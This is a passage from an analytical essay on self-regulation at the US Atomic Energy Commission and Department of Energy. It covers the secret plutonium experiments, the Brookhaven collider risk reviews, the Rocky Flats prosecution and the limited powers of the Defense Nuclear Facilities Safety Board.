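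The story became a scandal in 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients. President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, mostly doctors, ethicists, lawyers and historians from outside the government. In its *Final Report* (1995), the committee found no evidence that any of the eighteen patients had consented, except for an ambiguous note in the last patient's chart.

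The committee also published the AEC's reasons for secrecy. On 17 April 1947 an AEC official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, wrote that the agency should release no document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such documents should be classified as secret. He gave no military reason. The AEC was using a power meant for national security to protect itself from public criticism and lawsuits.

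In the same year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that researchers should experiment on patients only if the patients might benefit and had agreed. These were strict rules for the time. But the committee found little evidence that the AEC had told many of its researchers about them, let alone enforced them. In the early 1970s, AEC-funded scientists were still following up surviving patients from the plutonium experiments without telling them what they had been given. An internal AEC inquiry in 1974 ended this, which counts in favour of internal checks, although the inquiry came late.

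*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) lists medical experiments on unwitting Americans, including the plutonium injections, among the evidence that self-regulation worked poorly. This evidence is only partly convincing. Many American doctors in the 1940s, including some with no connection to nuclear weapons, experimented on patients without asking them. The committee also counted about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, and judged that most used too little radioactivity to do much harm. No one has shown that the plutonium killed any of the eighteen people injected. The AEC's conflict of interest is therefore a poor explanation for the experiments, but a good one for the secrecy, since an outside regulator could have published without fearing lawsuits.

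### Studies of the workers' health

For decades, the employer of the nuclear plants' workers also controlled the research on whether their ordinary work caused cancer. This was an ongoing question, whereas fallout and injections could be treated as isolated episodes.

In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso, of the University of Pittsburgh, to study the health of its contractors' workers. Ten years later Samuel Milham, a state health official in Washington, found more cancer deaths than expected among men who had worked at Hanford. The AEC asked Mancuso to endorse a statement that his own data showed no such excess. He refused, because he thought it was too early to tell. The AEC's successor ended his contract in 1977 and moved the work to its own contractors. Officials said that reviewers had criticised his slow progress and that he was close to retirement. Mancuso then published an analysis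 with the British epidemiologists Alice Stewart and George Kneale, which reported that low doses of radiation caused far more cancer than the official standards assumed.

Other scientists reanalysed the Hanford data and rejected much of this, so the government may have been right about the science. But the government had taken the data away from a researcher who would not sign its statement, so it could hardly expect the public to believe the studies that replaced his.

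By the summer of 1989 Congress was considering moving the research to a health agency. Energy Secretary James Watkins appointed a panel of academics, state health officials, epidemiologists and lawyers to review it. The panel reported in March 1990 that DOE had shown a continuing commitment to funding the research, but that there were limits to how well an organisation could study itself without a conflict of interest. Most of the researchers worked for DOE's main contractors, and outsiders found it hard to do studies because DOE did not open the work to competition. Which questions got studied often seemed to depend on the contractors' own interests. Some witnesses accused DOE of trying to influence results and others denied it. The panel said it was in no position to judge, but thought the suspicion itself needed a remedy.

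It proposed that the Department of Health and Human Services choose the research, arrange peer review and control access to the data. DOE would keep paying for the research, and its contractors could finish the studies they had begun. DOE would also put the basic data into a repository open to independent scientists. The two departments signed an agreement along these lines at the end of 1990, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the health department's research agency for workplace hazards, took over most of the studies of workers.

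There is some evidence that this worked. Scientists from the institute helped to assemble a study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in the United States, Britain and France. *Risk of cancer from occupational exposure to ionising radiation* (Richardson, Cardis and colleagues, 2015) reported that deaths from solid cancers among them rose with the dose, even though most of the workers had received small doses spread over many years. The result was unwelcome to anyone who ran a nuclear plant, and it was hard to dismiss as the work of an outsider with partial data. When Congress created a compensation programme for sick weapons workers in 2000, it gave the job of estimating their past doses to the health department too.

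Researchers could sometimes publish such findings under the old system, which makes the case weaker than it looks. In 1991 Steve Wing and colleagues, working under a DOE contract that predated the transfer, reported that cancer deaths at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rose with radiation dose. The transfer also left DOE in charge of the budget, so it could still shrink a programme whose results it disliked. The clearest achievement of the transfer was to let people outside the contractors see the data and compete to study them, which was valuable whether or not DOE had ever tampered with a result.

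### The collider at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, one of DOE's laboratories, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate the conditions just after the Big Bang. In 1999, before it started, worried readers asked *Scientific American* whether it could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this implausible, but the idea attracted press attention.

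Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the collider's safety: Wilczek himself, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss. Johnson repeats Judge Richard Posner's observation that each of them either planned to take part in the collider's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. Jaffe called the safety question "absurd" but said the director had to take it seriously because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation.

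The review is nonetheless a serious piece of physics. In the revised version of 2000, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which the collider might destroy the world:

- **A black hole.** By their estimate, gravity in the collisions would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force (a decimal point, 21 zeros and a 1), far too weak to make one.
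- **A collapse of empty space into a more stable state.** Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk of no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.
- **A dangerous strangelet.** Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage. They would also need a negative charge, since a positively charged lump would repel nuclei. Finally, the collider would have to be able to make one. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely, and all four would have to be true at once.

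They also pointed out that cosmic rays containing iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. But a strangelet made on the Moon would fly off at enormous speed and probably break apart, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might come to rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore calculated how often cosmic rays meet head-on in deep space, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* Strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them, and the explosions would look like supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be less than about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. The collider would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year,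 so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its planned ten years. The physicists concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Kent (2003) showed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this was a mistake. An annual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ over 500 million years gives an average of one disaster, or about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The calculation supported only the claim that the Earth would probably not be destroyed very early in that period.

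He objected mainly to the idea that a risk bound of this size was reassuring in itself. The usual way to compare a small chance of a large loss with other dangers is to multiply the probability by the number of deaths. With about six billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven reviewers had calculated their own bounds from the survival of the Moon, and these bounds varied with their assumptions about how strangelets form.

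| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Probability | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven review, most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Brookhaven review, middle case | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven review, least favourable assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

In the first version of the review, the least favourable limit had been ten times weaker, at about 1 in 10,000. The reviewers had said it still left "a comfortable margin of error".

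Kent asked readers to imagine that the collider was certain to kill exactly 120 people. No government would have approved it. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, he argued, because people generally regard one huge disaster as no better than the same number of deaths spread out. He also compared the CERN limit with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Applied consistently to the whole human population, that standard would require the risk of killing everyone to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The CERN limit was about two million times higher, even without counting future generations.

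Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists on the CERN team, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit on the risk by the world's population. This is a weak objection to multiplying probabilities by deaths, which regulators do routinely. It is a stronger objection to treating the limit as an estimate. The supernova evidence showed only that the risk was no higher than 2 in 100 million, and the true risk could be zero. Kent stressed this too, and said that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was right.

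The Brookhaven reviewers gave a better answer. They removed the word "comfortable", declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and rested their case on the physics. They wrote that someone can always invent a strangelet with just the properties needed to escape the cosmic-ray evidence, but that inventing it does not make the collider any more likely to produce one. This is probably right, and it is a good reason to think the collider was safe, but it was not the argument Brookhaven had publicised. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a companion paper from 2000, Kent noted that scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being true. But when the whole planet is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance that the theory is wrong matters.

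As Kent understood it, DOE had based its approval of the collider partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. In 2003 Brookhaven's website still referred readers to the first version.

No one outside DOE was in a position to make it reconsider the risk. Johnson reviewed the legal options. The 1974 Act had given the NRC no authority over such a machine. A citizen could not simply ask a court to stop it, because the federal government cannot be sued without its consent. One law lets people sue it for negligence, but only for money after the damage is done, and not over policy choices. Environmental law requires an agency to study a project's effects and publish its findings, but then lets the project go ahead. The general statute on federal agencies might allow a determined judge to review the decision, though Johnson thought most judges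 would find reasons not to. Walter Wagner, one of the worried readers of *Scientific American*, sued in San Francisco and New York, and neither court examined whether the risk was acceptable.

Johnson wanted judges to hear such cases. He argued that an agency and its scientists get most of the benefit of an experiment but share the danger with everyone else, so they will accept more risk than the public would. He also had other research in mind, including work on deadly viruses. One objection is that judges know little physics. In a 1987 case over the Nevada tests, a federal appeals court had described judges as "ill-equipped" to assess such safety decisions.

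Unlike the Utah sheep investigators, both groups of physicists in the collider case published their reasoning, so others could check it. Two Harvard physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, read the papers and thought they settled the matter, but Kent read them and found the errors within months. The Utah ranchers had to wait until 1979 for the evidence that might have won their case.

But no one had to act on the published criticism. Brookhaven ran the collider well past its planned ten years, raised the collision rate many times over and added copper and uranium nuclei, which the original review had not considered. In 2014 physicists there told Johnson that the collisions so far had caused no problems. He replied that this proved little, because a strangelet might take years to grow.

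Kent proposed agreeing on an acceptable level of risk before anyone builds such a machine, and including experts with no stake in the experiment. Such experts may be hard to find. In 1999, most of the people who understood strangelets best also wanted to see the collider's results.

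## What did self-regulation produce at the Department of Energy's plants and laboratories?

After 1975, DOE and its short-lived predecessor continued to set safety rules mainly through orders written into the operating contracts. DOE's regional operations offices (nine by 1990) interpreted these orders and reported to headquarters on how well the contractors followed them.

In 1990 Energy Secretary James Watkins invited the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the government's workplace safety regulator, to judge how well the department's self-regulation worked. OSHA's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Energy's Occupational Safety and Health Program* (1990) drew on inspections of eight sites and earlier visits to three weapons plants. The eleven sites employed about 40 per cent of the contractors' workers. The evaluation covered ordinary hazards such as chemicals, trenches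 and electricity, but not radiation.

OSHA found the most serious conflict in the operations offices. Each office had to make sure its contractor worked safely and also graded the contractor on safety, so a bad grade reflected on the office. The staff who checked workers' exposure to toxic substances had no sampling equipment and relied on the contractor's measurements. When workers complained to DOE about their exposure, the office asked the contractor to take the samples. Seven of the eight offices OSHA visited were seriously short of safety staff, and at three of them employees were leaving for jobs with the contractors.

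### What a contractor stood to lose

DOE could cancel a contract or decline to renew it, but it depended on a few companies to make its weapons materials, and the companies knew this. Offenhauer's Library of Congress history, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2009), reports that since the AEC's day contractors had tended to treat safety orders as goals they could reach over time.

A private manufacturer also has to worry about what an accident will cost. DOE reimbursed its contractors for the costs of accidents, fires, environmental damage and workers' compensation. It could refuse to pay for wilful misconduct or bad faith only if the contractor's senior officials were at fault.

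That left the award fee, a bonus that many contractors earned on top of their costs. In 1989 Watkins ordered that safety, health and the environment should count for 51 per cent of it. One major contractor's occupational safety rating then fell from "excellent" to "marginal", but its fee rose by $87,000. Occupational safety was still only a small part of the score, senior reviewers had softened the effect of the low rating, and the contractor had negotiated a larger base fee. According to OSHA, the non-profit contractors, which usually ran laboratories, had virtually no financial incentive to follow the safety rules.

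Managers faced few personal consequences for safety failures. At one site, a worker died because of failings in the safety programme, and OSHA found no sign of it in the performance reviews of the managers responsible.

### The warnings of 1981

GAO had described many of these problems nine years earlier. In August 1981, at the request of Representative Patricia Schroeder of Colorado, it reported that DOE was not doing enough to protect workers or to prepare for nuclear emergencies. DOE had done very little to bring older buildings up to current safety standards, and it relied heavily on contractors' own figures for the radioactivity their plants released. GAO also found that the safety staff at headquarters could not issue advisory safety orders until the programme offices agreed. Disagreements had delayed some orders by up to four years.

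DOE rejected most of the report that October. It replied that GAO had given too little credit to DOE's excellent record and had misunderstood its philosophy, which was that contractors and programme managers were responsible for safety. GAO agreed that managers should be responsible for day-to-day safety, and that DOE's record was at least as good as most industries'. But it argued that a good record could give false comfort, as it had at Three Mile Island, the commercial plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted in 1979. Meltdowns are so rare that even a badly run reactor will usually go decades without one.

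GAO thought an outside regulator would be the surest way to gain independence and public confidence, but it did not recommend one because it considered this impractical for the time being, given the secrecy at the weapons plants. It asked instead for a more powerful safety office inside DOE and a one-time NRC review of some facilities. DOE strongly opposed the NRC review.

In March 1981 a panel of the department's own experts, led by DOE official John Crawford, found only "isolated corrective measures" at the department's reactors in response to Three Mile Island. The NRC, meanwhile, was tightening its rules and stationing inspectors at every site it licensed. Offenhauer attributes part of the difference to the weapons build-up that began under President Carter and continued under President Reagan, when plants put off maintenance to meet production targets.

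In 1985 a report for Energy Secretary John Herrington called the department's work on safety, health and the environment "a disgrace". Herrington put the scattered safety offices under a new assistant secretary. This was roughly the internal reform GAO had wanted, but it had limited effect. By 1990 the new organisation had about 250 people, of whom only 14 had job titles in occupational safety or health. It also had twelve representatives at the sites, but they had no authority over the operations offices or the contractors, who ignored many of their findings.

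### The case for the contractors

The strongest evidence in DOE's favour still comes from *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987), a study of four of DOE's eleven large reactors by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences. It praised the production reactor contractors and reported that they lost one-tenth as many days to injury as industry did. The committee's members had experience mainly with commercial and naval reactors and had no obvious reason to flatter DOE.

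Some of the credit probably belongs to the safety habits that DuPont, which ran the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, had brought from its chemical plants. The contractors supplied the figures themselves, and OSHA later found a number of cases at DOE sites in which contractors had broken the federal rules for recording injuries to keep their rates low. Such violations are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, and OSHA did not show that they had occurred at the reactors in the Academy's study. OSHA rated the sites it visited, as a group, average for their size among the workplaces it inspected.

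But the same Academy study strongly criticised DOE's management of the reactors. It described "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors" and said that DOE relied almost entirely on them to identify safety problems. The committee suspected cracks in the Savannah River reactors. It also found large gaps in knowledge of how the production reactors would behave in a severe accident, such as a loss of cooling water. None of these reactors had a containment building like those at American commercial plants.

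In the same month, a House subcommittee heard about a building at Savannah River that was the country's only source of tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported that investigators had found the building's sprinkler system had no water supply. This kind of fault causes no lost working days until there is a fire.

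DOE shut down the reactor at Hanford in 1987, after reviews prompted by the Chernobyl disaster. In August 1988 it stopped making tritium at Savannah River for safety reasons, as Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* reported.

### Mercury at Oak Ridge and uranium at Fernald

DOE's plants first came under outside law because of pollution. In 1983 DOE released documents showing that its Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal law on hazardous waste. DOE answered that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it. While the case was pending, lawyers at the Department of Justice took the narrower view that DOE could escape only particular requirements, such as any that would prevent it from carrying out its nuclear work.

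On 13 April 1984 Judge Robert Taylor ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to the plant. According to a law journal summary, ELR's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), he also found that DOE had broken the water pollution law by discharging waste without a permit. He awarded no damages because of the plant's defence mission and DOE's promise to clean up. In 1987 DOE accepted that the hazardous waste law also covered the chemical part of "mixed" waste, which is both chemically hazardous and radioactive. But the law did not cover uranium, plutonium and similar materials, so DOE itself continued to regulate how they were handled.

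The Fernald plant near Cincinnati made uranium metal for the weapons programme. In late 1984 the public learned that its dust collectors had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium oxide. Neighbours then found out that uranium had contaminated private wells near the plant. DOE had known about the contamination since 1981. The neighbours sued the operating contractor, National Lead of Ohio, which said it had run the plant as the government directed. In 1989 the government settled the case for $78 million and paid the money itself, because it had promised to cover the company's liabilities.

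### The raid on Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In June 1989, FBI agent Jon Lipsky came to search the plant under the pretext of briefing its staff on ecoterrorism, while dozens of investigators from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency waited nearby (Young 2026, *Fifty for 150*). Investigators took 135 boxes of records from the plant and another 49 from DOE offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

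They were looking for evidence that DOE and its contractor, the aerospace company Rockwell International, had illegally stored, treated and dumped hazardous waste. That September Rockwell sued the government, claiming that its contract required it to break the hazardous waste law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract* (1989). The claim may have had some merit, because in August 1991 a federal court held that DOE itself had broken the law at Rocky Flats by storing mixed residues without a permit, according to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991). By then Watkins had replaced Rockwell with another company, EG&G.

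In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours and agreed to pay a fine of $18.5 million, which Voice Media Group's *Grand Illusions* calls unprecedented in size. Justice Department officials in Washington had at first thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough, while the lead trial attorney in Denver wanted $20 million to $30 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*.

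The settlement protected every individual from prosecution. The jurors of Special Grand Jury 89-2, who had heard 110 witnesses, had wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from DOE, but the United States Attorney refused to sign the indictment. Their report, *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (1992), accused DOE and its contractors of running "an on-going criminal enterprise". No court has tested that accusation against DOE's managers.

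Rocky Flats is strong evidence against self-regulation, because DOE supervised Rockwell throughout and rewarded it with fees. The case also counts against the outside regulators of the time. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the grand jurors wanted to denounce the Environmental Protection Agency and Colorado's health department as well, for failing to control the plant.

### Fines and exemptions

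One month after Rockwell's plea, the Supreme Court ruled for DOE in a suit Ohio had brought over waste at Fernald. The Court held that the state could not fine a federal agency for past violations of the hazardous waste and water pollution laws. Congress overturned the hazardous waste part of the ruling in October 1992 with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states and the Environmental Protection Agency fine federal agencies as they could private companies. DOE got three years to plan how to treat its mixed waste before it could face fines for storing it, because treatment often did not yet exist.

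Congress left DOE in charge of nuclear safety. In 1988, the year it created the Safety Board, it also authorised DOE to fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each violation of DOE's nuclear safety rules. But DOE could not use this power until it had written suitable regulations, and it did not begin issuing them until 1993. The fines also did not cover ordinary workplace hazards such as those OSHA had found.

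The law also exempted seven contractors by name, including the University of California, which ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and Associated Universities, which ran Brookhaven. Six were non-profit organisations, and the seventh, AT&T, ran Sandia National Laboratories without a fee. The case for the exemption was that these organisations earned little or nothing from which to pay a fine and might stop running the laboratories if they had to risk their own money. But OSHA found almost no other financial incentive for these contractors.

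### The Tiger Teams

In June 1989, the month of the Rocky Flats raid, Watkins announced a plan to change DOE's culture. He said the department had assumed that making nuclear materials and protecting health and the environment "were not compatible objectives". He began sending groups of safety and health experts, known as Tiger Teams, to inspect the main sites. They had visited 18 by the time of OSHA's report and later went to all the laboratories. OSHA's own inspectors joined the teams at three weapons plants. The teams found violations of OSHA standards, poor training and uncorrected hazards.

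The inspections were DOE's most vigorous self-regulation, and they showed that it could find its own faults when the secretary insisted, but fixing those faults was harder. The office that ran the inspections could not issue penalties, make sure that contractors corrected hazards, or directly change their fees. OSHA thought DOE needed a stronger and more independent internal safety office, and did not ask to take over the job itself.

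### The tritium leak at Brookhaven

In January 1997 Brookhaven announced that it had found tritium levels above the drinking-water standard in the groundwater near one of its research reactors. Bond (2018) describes the affair in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of Brookhaven National Laboratory*. He had chaired the laboratory's physics department and joined its temporary management that spring.

The tritium came from a pool of used reactor fuel. The laboratory had tested the pool for leaks, but the tests were not precise enough to detect the leak, and the two older monitoring wells near the reactor were in the wrong places. DOE and the laboratory had not drilled more wells there because they thought other contamination was more urgent.

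Bond considers the danger to health negligible. The whole pool held about as much tritium as the exit signs that airliners commonly carried at the time, and tests found none at the laboratory's boundary. But Long Island residents drink groundwater, and many were already angry about earlier chemical contamination. Senator Alfonse D'Amato and the local congressman, Michael Forbes, demanded an investigation.

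On 30 April the new energy secretary, Federico Peña, told Associated Universities that he was dismissing it. The group had run Brookhaven since the laboratory's founding in 1947. DOE's own review had faulted both the group and the department, finding that people in each assumed safety decisions were someone else's responsibility. The group's president, Lyle Schwartz, complained that Peña had given it no chance to defend itself, according to *Physics Today*. The dismissal made an example of the contractor, while DOE, which had also neglected the problem, stayed in charge. Because Associated Universities was exempt from fines, DOE had few penalties between a reprimand and dismissal.

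Licensing by an outside regulator might not have prevented the leak, since commercial reactors regulated by the NRC also leaked tritium. In 2005 the owner of the Braidwood plant in Illinois disclosed leaks that had begun in 1996.

### Secrecy, the arms race and the standards of the time

Private companies also polluted heavily in these decades. Brookhaven was one of twenty Long Island sites on the federal list of the most contaminated places, mainly because the army and the laboratory had disposed of pesticides and cleaning agents there. A regulator in the 1950s would have enforced the standards of the time, and probably would have allowed much of the pollution that the government later had to clean up. This defence of self-regulation is weaker for the years after 1970, when private companies had to obey new environmental and workplace laws while DOE argued that it was exempt.

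The production targets came from presidents and Congress, and an outside regulator would have felt the same pressure. But self-regulation affected how DOE responded to that pressure. At one operations office, inspectors found serious violations that would have cost several million dollars to correct. The office thought this too expensive, although its managers said they routinely approved production spending of the same size. The office did not have to justify that choice to anyone outside the department.

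Secrecy made outside regulation harder to introduce, as GAO's advice in 1981 shows. It also kept the people who might have demanded outside regulation from knowing what was happening. Fernald's neighbours, for example, could not complain about contaminated wells until someone told them about the contamination.

Brookhaven partly separates the effects of self-regulation from those of the arms race and secrecy, because it had no weapons quotas and did mostly open research. Environmental work still came second to science there, and a Tiger Team had complained of "an overemphasis on research" years before the leak. But the harm was far smaller than at the weapons plants. This suggests that the arms race and secrecy explain much of the scale of the damage at places like Rocky Flats, while self-regulation better explains why known problems went uncorrected for so long. In July 1980 GAO reported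 that DOE was failing to make required inspections at its uranium enrichment plants, putting production ahead of safety and sending workers' complaints back to the contractors. OSHA found similar problems across the department ten years later, after GAO had produced more than sixty reports and testimonies on safety, health and the environment at DOE's sites.

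## Can an advisory board that cannot enforce keep a self-regulating agency safe?

In 1987 and 1988 Congress debated what kind of outside body should oversee DOE's weapons plants. Two Senate committees wrote competing proposals for an independent board, which differed mainly over who would have the final say. Senator John Glenn's Committee on Governmental Affairs at first wanted a board that would make recommendations on nuclear safety. The proposal from Senator Sam Nunn's Committee on Armed Services expressly left the Secretary of Energy free to decline the board's advice. Neither proposal, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board described them in 1998, would have created a licensing agency like the NRC.

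Nunn's committee wanted the Secretary to keep the final say for national security reasons. It also thought DOE had managed safety well and quoted the National Academy of Sciences' praise for the reactor contractors. In September 1988, the House and Senate reached a compromise that adopted the committee's position on the board's power.

The President nominates the Safety Board's five members, and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, no more than three may belong to one party, and none may work for DOE or its contractors or have significant financial ties to them. Offenhauer thought the members' eminence was the key to the Board's power, which makes sense because the Board can't give orders.

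### From access to advice

In 2013 Congress added a mission statement to the Board's founding law, which the Board reprints in *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023). Under it, the Board advises the Secretary in the Secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of the defence nuclear facilities. Congress could hardly have described self-regulation more plainly. The Board's procedure runs roughly as follows:

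1. DOE and its contractors must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. In 2025 the Board had about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, with resident inspectors or other technical staff at five of them.
2. The Board investigates any event or practice that it thinks has harmed public health and safety or might do so. It also reviews the design of each new facility before construction begins.
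3. If it needs evidence, it can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and a federal court can punish anyone who ignores one. It can also require reports from the Secretary, who is legally bound to provide them.
4. When it finds a serious problem, it makes a formal recommendation and publishes it for comment. It has to consider whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible.
5. The Secretary must answer in writing and may accept or reject all or part of the recommendation. DOE then reports to Congress every year on its plans for carrying out whatever it has accepted.
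6. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health or safety, it must send its recommendations to the President and the Secretary of Defense as well.

After that, the Board can only persuade. It can't write DOE's rules, fine a contractor or close a plant, and even in an emergency someone else makes the decision. Its review of a new building is not allowed to delay construction. It has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, the Navy's reactors or the transport of nuclear material.

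Congress relied on the threat of embarrassment to make the Secretary of Energy follow the Board's recommendations. A Secretary who rejects a recommendation has to do so in writing, and the Board reports to Congress each year on its recommendations and any outstanding safety problems. By GAO's five criteria for a good overseer, the Board was strong on independence, expertise and openness to the public, but it had no enforcement authority.

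### What 174 acceptances were worth

By November 1998 the Board had issued 174 specific recommendations in 38 sets, and no Secretary had rejected any of them. This is good evidence that DOE's leaders took the Board seriously, but weaker evidence about safety. Rejecting a recommendation embarrasses the Secretary immediately, while accepting one causes no difficulty until someone has to do the work. The Board also had to consider feasibility, so it may have avoided recommendations DOE was likely to reject.

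Recommendation 93-6, from 1993, shows that DOE could accept a recommendation and then be slow to carry it out. The people who had spent their careers assembling, dismantling and testing nuclear weapons were retiring or losing their jobs, and much of what they knew about doing it safely was not written down. The Board wanted DOE to record this knowledge and keep access to the experts. The Secretary accepted in February 1994. In May DOE asked for another 45 days to write its plan, which it delivered in July. DOE promised an immediate review of staffing, but in September the Board complained that the resulting report gave neither the current staffing nor any recommendations for additional staff. At the end of the year experts were still leaving, and the Safety Board's annual report for 1994 described the work as "substantially behind schedule".

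Recommendation 94-1 concerned a more immediate danger. When the weapons plants stopped production, they left thousands of kilograms of unstable plutonium residues, along with corroding reactor fuel and highly radioactive liquids, in drums, tanks, pipes and storage pools. Some waste containers had bulged or ruptured. In 1994 the Board advised DOE to stabilise the hazardous solids and liquids within three years and to speed up its work on the fuel. The Board later said its pressure had helped persuade DOE to remove spent fuel faster from the K Basins, two pools near the Columbia River at Hanford.

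DOE did not finish in three years. In January 2000 the Board issued another recommendation, 2000-1, to speed up the work. Hanford's contractors emptied the pools of spent fuel in 2004 but did not remove the last of the radioactive sludge until 2019. So the recommendation did lead to safer storage, but very slowly. Even a regulator with the power to fine DOE might not have got the work done in three years, because DOE first had to build somewhere to put the fuel.

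The Board had a quicker success at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. In September 1994, routine site reviews found several violations of the limits meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction in stored nuclear material. DOE and its contractor investigated further, found major deficiencies in how the plant operated, and cut back its activities. The Board then recommended a full review of the plant's safeguards against such accidents. The Board didn't need the power to stop work, which it lacked, because the managers had cut the work back themselves.

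In the same year the Board noticed that DOE managers were accepting delays in complying with safety orders while they waited for new regulations, although senior officials had promised this would not happen. Like the Y-12 violations, this was a problem that an outsider with good access could catch early.

The later record is worse. In 2012 the Board recommended that DOE decontaminate a building at Savannah River, where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the annual limit. Six years later DOE had still not solved the problem to the Board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). DOE then rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of the tritium facilities at the same site, ending its record of accepting every recommendation.

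Formal recommendations have also become rare. The Board issued its most recent one in January 2024, on the transport of radioactive materials within Los Alamos, where the contractor had failed to analyse accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. The Board now works mostly through letters. In its 2025 review, GAO counted twenty letters from the 2024 fiscal year that identified safety issues. Ten of those letters required DOE to report back.

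### The 2018 order

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal safety board details fears*. The order also let DOE decide what the Board needed to see and withhold drafts and other documents that preceded a final decision. ProPublica reported that DOE might treat recommendations like the one about the Savannah River building as outside the Board's scope.

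The Board objected and held a public hearing in August. Its staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including details of a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and documents on safety problems at its plutonium facility. DOE officials replied that they were not changing their approach to safety (Insurance Journal, 2018).

The Board was in a poor position to defend itself that year. Two outside assessments, one by the National Academy of Public Administration and one by the NRC's inspector general, found it badly managed. They mainly blamed a "divisive and dysfunctional" relationship among the members, which had damaged morale and made people who dealt with the Board doubt it could do its job. The Board has since fixed most of what the reviewers criticised, but an adviser relies mainly on its reputation, and repeated years like that would weaken its influence.

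In December 2019, nineteen months after the order, Congress intervened by amending the law to limit the Secretary's power to refuse the Board access. It also barred the Board from publishing DOE's confidential deliberations, which would make little sense if the Board had no right to see them. GAO concluded in 2020 that DOE had been wrong to claim the power to decide what access was appropriate. DOE replaced the order, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on how access would work.

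### A board of one

The law requires three members for a quorum. The Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when only Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, and Patricia Lee remained. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that Summers's term ended on 18 October. The same 2019 law that had protected the Board's access lets a member stay after a term expires only if leaving would cost the Board its quorum. The Board had already lost its quorum, so Summers left. Lee, a radiation specialist who spent two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River's laboratory, has been the only member since.

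For the first year without a quorum, the chairperson can still issue recommendations and open investigations if another member agrees. That year ended in January 2026, but Lee had had no other member to agree with her since October. The Spokesman-Review quoted GAO's earlier warning that the Board would then be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". The Board's recommendations were already nonbinding, because a Secretary could always reject them, but the Board lost the power to issue advice that the Secretary has to answer.

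Before leaving, Summers delegated limited authority to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from DOE, according to Exchange Monitor. The Board's inspectors are also still working. But the Board now depends more than ever on cooperation that DOE has become much less willing to give.

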